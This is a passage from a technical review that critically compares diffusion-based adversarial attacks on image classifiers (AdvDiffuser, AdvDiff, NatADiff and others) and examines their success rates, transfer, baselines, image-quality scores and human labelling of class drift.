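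People can easily detect and report the second object if the questionnaire has an option for it. NatADiff's user study offered only the true class, the adversarial class or neither as answers, so participants who saw both apparently had to choose one.

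## Attack experiments: how often classifiers fail

A diffusion attack usually fools the classifier whose gradients guide it. In recent comparisons, success rates against ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier from 2016, range from 79% to almost 100%. Rates against classifiers whose gradients were not used range from about 10% to more than 70% and are much harder to interpret. All these rates count an attack as successful when the classifier's prediction differs from the intended label, so they may include pictures that the generator drew badly. Dai et al. and Collins et al. do not report how often classifiers fail on pictures from the same generators without adversarial guidance, but their results allow a rough, indirect estimate.

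### Classifiers trained to resist small changes

The 2023 AdvDiffuser experiments focused on adversarially trained classifiers. Chen and colleagues first attacked the gender classifier that Song and colleagues had trained for their GAN attack. It labels 97.3% of real faces correctly, and 76.5% when PGD can change each colour value by up to 8/255. When the attacks were set to generate female faces from noise, the classifier labelled 99.1% of AdvDiffuser's images as male, compared with 91.1% of the GAN's.

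Chen and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs to attack three adversarially trained models. Two were the convolutional networks then ranked highest on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of resistance to norm-bounded attacks. With a limit of 4/255, the strongest known norm-bounded attacks leave the three models with accuracies of 38.1%, 34.9% and 29.2%. AdvDiffuser left them with 0.5%, 0.2% and 0.6%. Two versions of the geometry-aware attack, which won a 2021 competition for unrestricted attacks, left accuracies between 1.0% and 5.6%.

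The results on CIFAR-10 are weaker. In the table's caption, Chen and colleagues call the numbers attack success rates, but they make sense only as remaining accuracy, the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly. If they were success rates, AdvDiffuser would have fooled an undefended classifier just 0.27% of the time. Three robust classifiers had remaining accuracies of 9.8%, 11.1% and 11.8%, which means the attack succeeded 88% to 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues claim in the abstract that success rates are close to 100% against the most robust models, which fits the ImageNet results but not these three.

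The gap between the two datasets may be due more to the attack's settings than to the classifiers. AdvDiffuser could take up to 10,000 attack steps per picture on ImageNet but 100 on CIFAR-10, and its distance limit, relative to the noise schedule, was four times as loose on ImageNet.

The ImageNet experiment shows that the models' resistance to small changes did not carry over to the larger changes AdvDiffuser made. The reference accuracies of 29% to 38% apply to changes of at most 4/255, whereas AdvDiffuser has no limit on the total change, and the models were not trained to resist larger changes. The figures therefore do not show that AdvDiffuser is better than norm-bounded attacks at the same task.

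Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues compared a normally trained network that reached 94.7% with an adversarially trained model that reached 90.2%. Their ImageNet table omits the three robust models' accuracy on the unaltered photographs, so an unknown share of the errors under attack would have occurred without it.

### AdvDiff's comparison on ResNet-50

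Dai and colleagues ran several attacks against the same classifiers and averaged the results over five runs. They used the official code for DiffAttack but had to write their own version of AdvDiffuser. The table gives success rates on an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained one, and an ordinary one protected by DiffPure. DiffPure adds noise to each incoming image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it before classification, which should also remove any faint adversarial pattern. AutoAttack is a standard suite of norm-bounded attacks.

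| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained | Behind DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 95.1% | 56.2% | 22.2% |
| GAN attack (BigGAN) | 96.8% | 81.5% | 40.1% |
| AdvDiffuser (Dai and colleagues' version) | 95.4% | 90.6% | 28.9% |
| DiffAttack | 92.8% | 88.4% | 30.6% |
| AdvDiff | 99.8% | 92.4% | 41.6% |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 94.5% | 75.2% |

All six attacks succeed more than 92% of the time on the ordinary classifier, so the differences there matter little. The comparison may also put AdvDiffuser at a disadvantage. Its original version achieved 99.4% on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with 90.6% for the version in this table, though the two groups used different models and pictures.

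The attacks differ more clearly against adversarial training, which lowers AutoAttack's success by 39 percentage points but that of the diffusion attacks by only four to seven. In MNIST tests of LeNet5, a small classifier for handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced PGD's success from 99.8% to 25.6%, but AdvDiff's only from 94.2% to 88.6%. Dai and colleagues attribute such results to the lack of a noise-like pattern in unrestricted examples. But the attacks would also keep succeeding if they changed the image's true class, because a classifier trained to answer "3" for a digit that has become an 8 would be wrong.

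The DiffPure column includes errors that the defence itself causes. Collins and colleagues applied DiffPure to photographs that PGD had altered to fool ResNet-50. Eight other classifiers mislabelled 7% of these photographs on average before purification and 22% afterwards, so most of the errors after purification came from DiffPure. If it caused errors at a similar rate in Dai and colleagues' tests, the 28.9% for AdvDiffuser and the 30.6% for DiffAttack are only slightly above what DiffPure would produce by itself.

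Untargeted AdvDiff's 75.2% is well above that level, so it probably reflects changes that purification could not undo. These could be visible features that mislead the classifier, or signs that the picture no longer shows the requested class. The GAN attack is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. It survived DiffPure about as often as ordinary AdvDiff, and Dai and colleagues say that it frequently produces pictures of the wrong class, which purification cannot correct.

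### From one classifier to another

Transfer matters to an attacker who cannot obtain the victim's gradients. It could also matter to a tester, because an error that many classifiers share is less likely to be peculiar to one. Collins and colleagues made the largest comparison here. They generated 2,000 images for each NatADiff experiment and tested nine classifiers, using three of them in turn as the surrogate.

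The NatADiff paper also ran AdvDiff's guidance in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator that NatADiff uses, but without NatADiff's mixed prompt or transformed copies. The attacks on photographs, including DiffAttack and ACA, started from a standard set of ImageNet pictures. NCF (Natural Color Fool) alters only a photograph's colours.

The table gives the success rate on the surrogate and the average on the other eight classifiers, rounded to whole percentages. Collins and colleagues' own averages include the surrogate and are therefore higher.

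| Attack | ResNet-50 as surrogate | Eight others | Inception-v3 as surrogate | Eight others | ViT-H as surrogate | Eight others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered photographs) | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| PGD | 99 | 7 | 100 | 7 | 96 | 6 |
| AutoAttack | 100 | 8 | 100 | 8 | 100 | 7 |
| NCF | 75 | 30 | 67 | 26 | 51 | 17 |
| DiffAttack | 93 | 42 | 75 | 27 | 73 | 21 |
| ACA | 79 | 50 | 68 | 50 | 76 | 50 |
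| Plain guidance, random target | 100 | 31 | 100 | 34 | 93 | 34 |
| Plain guidance, similar target | 100 | 39 | 100 | 38 | 99 | 36 |
| NatADiff, random target | 97 | 52 | 98 | 50 | 99 | 70 |
| NatADiff, similar target | 99 | 64 | 99 | 63 | 100 | 66 |

PGD and AutoAttack hardly transferred. NatADiff had the highest average success rate on the other classifiers when it targeted a similar class, except with ViT-H as the surrogate. There, its random targets did even better, for a reason that has little to do with shared weaknesses. Two of the eight other classifiers had undergone adversarial training, and NatADiff fooled them about as often as the rest. Results were similar on Oxford Pets, a collection of cat and dog photographs sorted by breed. With five generated images per breed, NatADiff's transfer rates ranged from 28% to 58%, compared with 17% to 37% for plain guidance.

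The newest of the nine classifiers, Max-ViT, dates from 2022, so the table gives little basis for predicting how a classifier from 2025 or 2026 would do.

Laboratories report similar success rates for attacks on the surrogate but different rates for transfer to other models. DiffAttack's success rate on ResNet-50 itself was 92.8% for Dai and colleagues and 92.5% for Collins and colleagues. When the attack was transferred from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, a deeper version of the same network, Dai and colleagues measured 21.1% and Collins and colleagues 52.5%. Dai and colleagues started from generated pictures and Collins and colleagues from photographs, which may explain part of the difference.

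Some of Dai and colleagues' transfer results look unreliable for another reason. BEiT, a transformer classifier, failed on 78% to 82% of the images from every diffusion attack they tested, whereas ViT-B, another transformer, failed on 17% to 36%. Such a high rate for every attack suggests that something other than the attacks caused it, perhaps how the images were prepared for BEiT. The appendix also gives 38.6% for DiffAttack on BEiT where the main paper gives 78.0%, so at least one figure must be wrong.

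AdvProp, one of the defended models, shows a similar pattern, with error rates of 70% to 95% across all the attacks. The paper claims that AdvDiff does slightly better than DiffAttack against eight defences, averaging 36.8% to DiffAttack's 36.2%, but without AdvProp both average 29.3%.

### Querying the victim directly

In a more recent experiment, the attacker queries the target classifier instead of relying on transfer. Chen, Cheng and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven classifiers: five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and two MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. With at most 720 queries per image and no change to the text prompt, their attack reduced the classifiers' average accuracy to 12.1%. The best transfer attack, a version of APA, reduced it to 17.7%.

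The querying attacker reads the victim's class probabilities hundreds of times per image, which a real system may not allow, while the transfer attacker never contacts the victim. For each victim, Chen, Cheng and colleagues used every other model as a surrogate, including poorly matched ones, and averaged the transfer results. An attacker who chose a well-matched surrogate, or combined several, might do better than 17.7%.

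Much of the new method's advantage may come from its access to the classifier's probabilities. On ResNet-50, it beat a version of an older attack that uses only the predicted label, even when the older attack had ten times as many queries.

Guidance from the text prompt made the attacks more effective when queries were scarce. Adaptive-target guidance, which steers towards the victim classifier's second-ranked class, reduced average accuracy by another 4.1 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on which of six search methods it was used with. Target-search guidance, which alters the embedding of the original class name, reduced it by 5.9 to 24.6 points at 60 queries per round. The second comparison is uneven because the search for a new embedding can add 305 queries to a budget of 360.

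These attacks have a much clearer baseline than attacks that start from noise. The photographs and the eleven classifiers are the same as in DiffAttack's tests, where the classifiers mislabelled only about 11% of the unaltered photographs. Reconstruction probably adds few errors, since ResNet-50 and ViT-B still labelled more than 85% of the photographs correctly after reconstruction with weak adaptive-target guidance. Most of the fall in accuracy to 12.1% must therefore come from the attack, whether by misleading the classifiers or by changing what the pictures show.

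### How many pictures would have failed anyway?

No such baseline exists for pictures generated from noise. Collins and colleagues compare theirs with unaltered photographs, on which the nine classifiers have an average error rate of 5.7%. With ViT-H as the surrogate and random targets, plain guidance gives error rates between 31.9% and 36.0% on the other eight classifiers. These rates are about six times the average for photographs, but the difference doesn't isolate the effect of guidance. Stable Diffusion's pictures differ from photographs even without guidance, and classifiers may find them harder or easier. ViT-H's results illustrate why photographs are a poor substitute for a baseline. Of the nine classifiers, it makes the most errors on photographs (10.9%) but the fewest on pictures that plain guidance produced with the other two surrogates.

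Let $A$ again be the attack success rate, and let $b$ be the error rate on the same generator's pictures without guidance. The attack deserves credit only for pictures that the classifier would otherwise have labelled as intended. If $E$ is their share of all pictures, then

$$A - b \;\leq\; E \;\leq\; \min(A,\; 1-b)$$

The lower limit holds because at most a share $b$ of the pictures can fail both with and without guidance. The upper limit holds because only a share $1-b$ can change from right to wrong. An experimenter can count $E$ directly by generating each picture twice from the same noise, once with guidance and once without.

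Three of Collins and colleagues' results suggest that $b$ is high for Stable Diffusion with these prompts.

The choice of surrogate makes little difference to how often plain guidance fools the other classifiers. ResNet-152 mislabels 32.1% of the pictures when the gradients come from ResNet-50, a close relative, and 33.4% when they come from ViT-H, which has a quite different architecture. DiffAttack's errors do depend on the gradients, and ResNet-152 mislabels 52.5% of its pictures with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 17.2% with ViT-H.

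A second clue comes from a simple defence in which the classifier averages its predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each picture. The defence causes few errors on photographs. It cuts ResNet-50's error rate from 99.6% to 35.2% on the plain-guidance pictures made with ResNet-50's own gradients. With the same defence, the eight other classifiers have error rates between 25.5% and 33.4% on these pictures. Once the defence has disrupted the pattern aimed at ResNet-50, ResNet-50 therefore does almost as well as classifiers the attack never used.

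Collins and colleagues show that a picture made with plain guidance barely differs from the one made without it, and they describe the difference as equivalent to a norm-bounded change. Norm-bounded changes hardly transfer to other classifiers, as the PGD results show. So if the guided pictures are unguided pictures plus a faint pattern, other classifiers should make nearly the same errors on both.

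An unguided control would therefore probably have shown an error rate of around 30%. The small test of NatADiff under weak guidance from ViT-H agrees with this estimate, although that test kept the mixed prompt. Lin and colleagues' screening of classes for SD-NAE, which used a different setup, implies an unguided error rate above 7.5% for ResNet-50, but not how far above.

With $b$ at 30%, the inequality gives very different answers for different results:

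| Result, with random targets | Success rate $A$ | Share that the attack turned from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance, on its surrogate ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 69.6% to 70% |
| Plain guidance from ViT-H, on the eight others | 34% | 4% to 34% |
| NatADiff from ResNet-50, on the eight others | 52% | 22% to 52% |

The true values should lie near the lower limits unless guidance also corrected many errors, which we have no reason to expect. Plain guidance aimed at a random class would then barely transfer. Choosing a similar class helps a little. With ResNet-50's gradients, it raises the error rate from 32% to 44% on ResNet-152, but only from 26% to 30% on ViT-H. This difference is consistent with genuine transfer between related networks.

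NatADiff does considerably better than the estimated baseline. The mixed prompt explains only a small part of the difference, adding about five points in the test of mixing weights. Most of the difference comes with NatADiff's other changes, such as earlier guidance and transformed copies, which give the surrogate more influence over visible content. The control would show that this influence caused the extra errors, but not whether the classifiers mislabeled the images.

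A baseline error rate from one generator does not apply to another. Dai and colleagues used a latent diffusion model trained on ImageNet's own classes, and their AutoAttack results give a rough upper limit on its baseline. They applied AutoAttack to the model's unguided pictures, adding a faint pattern aimed at ResNet-50. Such patterns barely transfer to the transformers ViT-B and DeiT-B, which had error rates of 9.3% and 8.9% on the altered pictures. Their error rates on the unguided pictures alone are unlikely to be much higher, since the pattern would rarely correct a mistake. On AdvDiff's pictures the rates were 17.8% and 17.6%, so the attack may have roughly doubled the number of errors.

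Another difference is that Dai and colleagues' model receives a class number that it learned from ImageNet, while Stable Diffusion receives only the class name. If Stable Diffusion generates the wrong kind of object for an ambiguous name such as "crane", every classifier that labels the image correctly will be counted as fooled.

ACA may have a similar problem, even though it starts from photographs. Its average success rate on the other eight classifiers is 50% with each of the three surrogates. Either it finds weaknesses that all these classifiers share, or many of the errors come from redrawing the picture. Running ACA without its attack loss would help distinguish these explanations.

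### Artefacts in the attacks on ViT-H

NatADiff's random-target attacks with ViT-H as the surrogate fool the eight other classifiers 70% of the time, compared with 50% to 52% for the other surrogates. Collins and colleagues report that artefacts in the pictures "artificially inflate" the 70% rate, and that this happened only for random targets with ViT-H. They therefore reject the higher rate as evidence that a larger and more accurate classifier makes a better surrogate.

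NatADiff attributes this to ViT-H separating unrelated classes more accurately than the other classifiers do, which makes it harder to generate a natural picture of the intended class that ViT-H assigns to an unrelated one. The method therefore uses stronger guidance against ViT-H. The guidance scale starts at 100 and can rise to 300 over five attempts, whereas for ResNet-50 it starts at 50 and can rise only to 110.

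A smaller test, with 50 pictures per setting, used ViT-H as the surrogate and varied the starting scale. At a scale of 20, an average of 29% of the pictures fooled the other eight classifiers. At 200, the average was 77%, only nine percentage points below the rate on ViT-H itself. Even a strong classifier will rarely return the requested class for a badly damaged picture. An unguided control would not remove these cases, because the guidance caused the damage, so someone has to look at the pictures to find them.

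Target classes that resemble the intended class need weaker guidance, and Collins and colleagues saw no comparable damage with them. The 66% success rate for these targets is therefore the better estimate of how often NatADiff's attacks transfer from ViT-H, although people also find similar classes harder to tell apart.

### White-box, transfer and robust-model results compared

A white-box attack uses the victim classifier's own gradients. White-box success gives the strongest evidence that guidance caused an error, because a high baseline error rate is unlikely to explain success rates near 100%. But it is a poor reason to prefer a diffusion attack, since PGD, which uses no diffusion model, fooled ResNet-50 in 99.4% of cases at 0.3 seconds per image, while NatADiff fooled it in 96.9% at 103 seconds per image.

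Much of NatADiff's white-box success also depends on a pattern fitted to the surrogate, ResNet-50. When DiffPure was used to purify NatADiff's random-target images before classification, ResNet-50's error rate fell from 97% to 56%, and the other classifiers' error rates were between 42% and 57%. Purification mostly preserves an image's visible content, so that content misled the surrogate no more than it misled most of the other classifiers.

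Transfer can reveal faults that classifiers share, but only a transfer rate above the error rate on unguided images is evidence of this, and the excess may still include images whose class has changed. The results would be more informative if they included the wrong label each classifier returns. Collins and colleagues count any label other than the intended class as a success, even when the attack aimed at a particular label. In one example, they requested a tiger and aimed at "toilet paper", and the reported labels include "tiger cat", a different ImageNet class. If a second classifier returns the target label, it may share the surrogate's shortcut or may have correctly recognised the target object. If it returns an unrelated label, a generator error or an artefact is more likely.

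Success against an adversarially trained classifier suggests that the attack made visible changes, because such classifiers largely ignore faint patterns. This makes it more relevant than ordinary white-box success to a tester looking for misleading content. But class drift can imitate this result more easily than any other, so AdvDiffuser's 99.1% success with generated faces does not show that the classifier misclassified them.

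## Image-quality scores: what they say about naturalness

Attack success rates do not measure how the pictures look, so researchers usually report image-quality scores as well. These scores can show which of two attacks damages the pictures more, if both run under the same conditions. They do not measure whether a picture shows its intended class, although Dai and colleagues use one of them, recall, for that purpose.

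### How the scores work

FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real photographs. Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, turns each image into 2,048 numbers, the features it computes just before it assigns a class. If $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the mean and covariance of these features for the generated images, and $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ those for the photographs, then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_g - \mu_r\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big)$$

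The inception score (IS) needs no photographs. Inception-v3 gives each image $x$ a probability $p(y \mid x)$ for every class $y$, and $p(y)$ is the average of these probabilities over the whole set:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y))\big)$$

The Inception Score is high when its classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many classes. With 1,000 classes, the score cannot exceed 1,000.

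Precision and recall also use a network's features. To compute precision, one draws a ball around each real photograph, just large enough to reach a fixed number of its nearest neighbours among the other photographs. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball, and it roughly measures realism. Recall, which roughly measures variety, is the share of real photographs that fall inside at least one ball when the balls are drawn around the generated images instead.

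LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares one image with one reference image. It passes both through a network, typically one trained for classification, and adds up the weighted differences between their features at several layers, so identical images score 0. The weights are learned from people's judgements of which images look alike.

SSIM (structural similarity) uses no neural network. It compares matching windows of two images $x$ and $y$:

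$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

LPIPS and SSIM compare each picture with a reference image. FID, precision and recall compare a set of pictures with a reference set, and the inception score uses no reference images.

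### AdvDiff's comparison

Dai and colleagues scored the ImageNet pictures from several attacks and from the unguided generators:

| Pictures | FID | IS | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model, unguided | 12.3 | 385.5 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| AdvDiff | 16.2 | 343.8 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| DiffAttack | 20.5 | 264.3 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 22.8 | 220.8 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
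| AdvDiffuser | 26.8 | 206.8 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| BigGAN, unguided | 19.3 | 250.3 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| BigGAN, attacked | 25.4 | 129.4 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| SAGAN, unguided | 41.9 | 26.7 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| SAGAN, attacked | 52.8 | 12.5 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Of the diffusion attacks, AdvDiff worsens FID, IS and precision the least. Its FID is still about 31% higher than the unguided generator's, although Dai and colleagues write that AdvDiff does not reduce generation quality. The attack on BigGAN raised FID by the same percentage. Based on precision, 30% of AdvDiffuser's pictures lie outside every neighbourhood of real photographs, compared with 6% of the unguided ones.

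Some of these differences may be invisible to people, because a faint pattern that misleads Inception-v3 also changes its features and therefore the scores. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this for the inception score (IS), which they found depends heavily on how well an attack transfers. AdvDiff misled Inception-v3 least often (14.9%) and has the highest IS of the attacks, while DiffAttack and untargeted AdvDiff misled it more than 40% of the time and have much lower scores. But AdvDiffuser has the lowest IS of the four with a transfer rate of only 20%, so transfer cannot fully explain the differences in IS.

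FID values also can't be meaningfully compared between tables. Unaltered photographs scored 58.0 in the tests of Collins and colleagues and 57.8 in those of Chen, Cheng and colleagues, far worse than the 12.3 of Dai and colleagues' generated pictures. Since real photographs are not less natural than generated ones, the likely reason is that these sets contained only 1,000 photographs, and FID tends to come out too high for small sets. Even within Collins and colleagues' table, pictures from plain classifier guidance scored better (48.9) than the real photographs, probably because there were twice as many of them.

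### Recall as a sign of flipped labels

Dai and colleagues argue that a rise in recall indicates flipped labels, their term for pictures of the wrong class. Attacked BigGAN pictures fit this account, with lower precision and higher recall than the unguided ones. SAGAN's recall also rose, but its precision rose too, from 0.50 to 0.58, although the paper's text describes a decrease in precision for GAN-based methods.

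Recall is calculated without labels, so it cannot show how often an attack flips them. Dai and colleagues' reading of recall would imply that diffusion attacks flip hardly any labels, because recall stays between 0.73 and 0.76 for the unguided diffusion model and all four diffusion attacks. But if a generator drew one perfect picture of each of the 1,000 classes and matched every one to the wrong request, its recall, precision, FID and IS would be the same as if every match were correct.

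BigGAN's recall may also have risen because the attack moved the GAN's inputs away from the centre of the distribution it was trained on. Very high precision with very low recall is characteristic of a GAN that uses only inputs near that centre, which gives typical pictures with little variety. Moving the inputs outwards would restore some variety and lose some quality, whether or not any picture changed class. BigGAN's attacked pictures may well include many flipped labels, but recall does not measure label changes.

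Dai and colleagues point out that BigGAN's adversarial images do much better on scores that don't use a reference image than on scores that do. On TReS, a network that predicts people's ratings of image quality, they reach 80.3, close to AdvDiff's 82.1. On the scores that use a reference, they get an LPIPS of 0.50 and an SSIM of 0.32. This suggests that the attack replaced each picture with a quite different one of decent quality. If the request was for a mushroom, the new picture could show either another mushroom or an object of the target class.

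### Two LPIPS values for AdvDiffuser

In their own tests on ImageNet, Chen and colleagues measured an LPIPS of 0.03 to 0.05 and an SSIM of 0.97 to 0.99 for AdvDiffuser. Dai and colleagues measured an LPIPS of 0.21 and an SSIM of 0.84 for the same method.

The two groups tested different things. Chen and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs, using each as the reference image, and the method's mask kept much of each picture close to the original. Dai and colleagues do not state which reference image they used for their own version of AdvDiffuser. If they ran it from noise, no mask kept the picture close to a photograph.

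A difference in how the two groups computed LPIPS probably didn't cause the discrepancy, because their scores for the geometry-aware attack nearly agree. Dai and colleagues report 0.24 and 0.32 for two versions of it, and Chen and colleagues report 0.24 and 0.34 for closely related versions against one of their robust classifiers. The set-up or the new implementation of AdvDiffuser seems a more likely cause.

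Another entry in Dai and colleagues' table raises doubts about its reference images. AutoAttack, which may change each colour value by at most 8/255, has an SSIM of 0.21. The part of SSIM that depends on contrast and structure can be rewritten in terms of the variance $\sigma_\delta^2$ of the change:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_\delta^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}$$

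On the scale from 0 to 255, $\sigma_\delta^2$ is at most 64, and $C_2$ is usually 58.5. Since $\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$ is at least half of $\sigma_\delta^2$, the expression cannot fall below $1 - 64/(32 + 58.5)$, or about 0.29. The brightness term stays close to 1 except in nearly black areas. An average of 0.21 is therefore practically impossible if Dai and colleagues compared each picture with its own original and used the standard constants.

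AdvDiff's own scores are excellent, with an LPIPS of 0.03 and an SSIM of 0.96, but we don't know which reference pictures they were measured against. If the references were unguided pictures from the same starting noise, the scores would be direct evidence that the guidance barely changed the pictures, and so rarely changed their class. The table alone doesn't support that conclusion. Collins and colleagues' observation that plain guidance leaves a picture almost unchanged supports it better.

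### Scores under stronger guidance

Lee and colleagues measured how the scores change as guidance gets stronger, for their own version of AdvDiff's guidance and for DPAC, which removes part of the classifier's gradient.

| Guidance strength | FID, AdvDiff's guidance | FID, DPAC | IS, AdvDiff's guidance | IS, DPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.4 | 35.7 | 33.3 | 34.3 |
| 1 | 35.0 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
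| 2 | 34.7 | 33.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| 5 | 39.9 | 35.1 | 24.8 | 28.5 |
| 10 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 20.6 | 22.9 |

Up to a guidance strength of 2, AdvDiff and DPAC differ by less than one FID point. In this range, FID improves slightly as guidance gets stronger while IS gets worse, so the two scores give conflicting evidence about image quality. At strengths of 5 and 10, both scores show a drop in quality, which is smaller for DPAC. The example images at strength 10 show the same difference, with corrupted colours and distorted shapes from AdvDiff and more coherent objects from DPAC.

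Each setting used only 1,300 pictures, 13 for each of 100 classes. Lee and colleagues concede that this is a small number for estimating absolute FID values. They used the same noise for both methods, which makes the comparison more reliable. However, the table has no row for unguided pictures, so it does not show how much even the weakest guidance worsens the scores.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues report a baseline FID of 57.8 for the unaltered photographs. Their most effective attack without text guidance scored 59.6 at 720 queries per image. Adding guidance towards the name of the victim's second-ranked class raised FID to 63.0 at a guidance scale of 1.5 and to 67.4 at 2.5. Guidance also raised FID with their other five search methods. The scores that compare each image with a reference also worsened. Against ResNet-50, with fewer queries and a scale of 1.5, LPIPS rose from 0.108 to 0.133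 and SSIM fell from 0.683 to 0.664.

The increase in FID seems to come from specifying the competing class and not simply from a more successful attack. Chen, Cheng and colleagues gradually shifted the weight from target-search guidance, which specifies no other class, to guidance towards the competing class. FID rose steadily from 59.9 to 63.6 on ResNet-50, while the classifier's accuracy showed no consistent trend. FID would rise if features of the competing class entered the images, such as another breed's markings on a dog. It would also rise if the extra guidance caused general damage, such as a smeared coat, and the score cannot distinguish between the two.

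Very small differences in these scores mean little, because one of the attacks without text guidance scored 57.6, slightly better than the untouched photographs. The rise of at most 0.7 with target-search guidance is therefore hard to distinguish from no change.

### Distance to ImageNet-A

Collins and colleagues wanted to know whether NatADiff's images resemble natural errors as well as ordinary photographs. They therefore computed a second FID against ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues, who compiled this collection, kept 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes that ResNet-50 got wrong. Collins and colleagues treat a low distance to it as a sign that generated images are close to natural errors. These are their results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

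| Images | IS | FID to ordinary photographs | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 26.8 | 64.1 | 76.8 |
| NatADiff, random target | 26.0 | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| ACA | 23.9 | 65.0 | 77.9 |
| NCF | 30.4 | 69.7 | 85.5 |
| Plain guidance, random target | 38.3 | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| Plain guidance, similar target | 38.5 | 50.2 | 92.7 |
| Unaltered photographs | 55.0 | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| NatADiff, similar target | 43.2 | 51.4 | 95.9 |

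NatADiff's images are much closer to ImageNet-A than those from plain guidance when the targets are random. With similar targets, they score better on both other measures but are further from ImageNet-A than anything else in the table, including ordinary photographs. Collins and colleagues' explanation is that natural errors often blend unrelated classes, such as a bus and a snowplough, and that similar targets produce less of this blending.

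DiffAttack doesn't fit that reading, because it scores slightly better than NatADiff without deliberately adding misleading context. DiffAttack, ACA and NCF start with photographs that have a distance of 94.7 and lower it by 9 to 18 points. This counts against Collins and colleagues' suggestion that the attacks inherit their low distance from those photographs.

A simpler explanation is that the distance partly measures how uncertain Inception-v3 is. In this table, images with a lower inception score are almost always closer to ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that are hard for classifiers, and their features are probably less typical of any one class. An attack could move its images closer to ImageNet-A by smearing textures as well as by adding snowbanks. Very heavy damage has a different effect. NatADiff's random-target images against ViT-H, which contain visible artefacts,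 have an inception score of only 15.3 but are far from both collections, at 88.0 and 93.5.

The choice of classes may matter too, because ImageNet-A covers only a fifth of ImageNet's classes. A set with a different mix of subjects will be further from ImageNet-A even if its errors are of the same kind. To test the measure on real photographs alone, one could take ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes, separate those a classifier gets wrong from those it gets right, and measure each group's distance from ImageNet-A. Unless the misclassified pictures are clearly closer, a low distance is poor evidence of natural errors.

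### Why a good score can go with the wrong class

FID and inception score are not useful for a single image. FID needs a covariance, which one image does not have. The inception score of one image is always 1, because the average prediction over the set is the prediction for that image. Precision can be computed for each image, but it only measures whether the image lies close to some real photograph of any class, so a realistic banana would normally pass even if the requested class was a burger.

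FID can even improve as pictures drift, as it did when Collins and colleagues raised NatADiff's mixing weight.

LPIPS and SSIM can be applied to single images, but an image's similarity to a reference does not determine its class. For example, a mirrored photo of a burger still shows a burger but can have a low SSIM against the original.

Because the scores are computed from a classifier's features, they are also open to the kind of error under study. If Inception-v3 relies on the same shortcut as the victim classifier, its features may place an adversarial image of a burger among images of bananas. The results for plain guidance hint that faint patterns can affect the scores. With random targets, its inception score was 33.7 when the attack used Inception-v3 as the surrogate, compared with 38.3 and 38.9 for the other two surrogates. The difference did not appear with similar targets, perhaps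 because Inception-v3 then confidently predicted a neighbouring class, which the inception score does not penalise.

### What a comparison of scores can establish

When two attacks are scored with the same reference set, number of images and mix of classes, a large difference in FID or precision is good evidence that one changes the overall look of its pictures more than the other. Lee and colleagues found such a difference at the strongest guidance. A very poor score can also be a sign that a success rate is misleading, as with NatADiff's damaged pictures against ViT-H. Scoring unguided pictures as well separates the attack's effect from the generator's faults.

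LPIPS and SSIM are most informative when they compare the guided picture with the unguided picture generated from the same noise. If the two are almost identical, they very probably have the same true class. That class may still be wrong, because the generator can make errors without guidance. The inference is also less reliable for classes that differ only in small details. If the two pictures differ a lot, the class may have changed, so people most need to check these cases.

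FID and precision could also become more sensitive to class drift if researchers calculated them separately for each intended class. Pictures requested as burgers would then be compared only with real burgers, and a set containing many bananas would score badly. This would require far more pictures per class than Lee and colleagues' 13. The scores would also still average over the set, so a few bananas among hundreds of good burgers would barely affect them.

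## Human labelling: how often the true class has changed

The true class of an adversarial image is the class careful viewers would give it, so measuring class drift means asking people what the images show. Collins and colleagues asked people this about NatADiff images, and 9% of the answers did not name the intended class. Other groups asked people a different question, inspected the images themselves or relied on automated scores. Some of the best human data are on handwritten digits.

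### Real, altered, or a different class?

People can judge whether a picture looks real, whether someone has altered it, or which class it shows, but only the judgement of class measures drift. A flawless picture of a banana looks real and unaltered even if the attacker requested a burger, and a burger with a blue bun looks altered but is still a burger.

Zhang and colleagues asked people about class in their experiment on digits but about alteration in their experiment on ImageNet, where they used their diffusion method to alter 1,000 photographs. They showed people each altered photograph beside its original and asked which one a computer had modified. People chose wrongly in 31.2% of cases at the attack's weakest setting and 25.4% at its strongest, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

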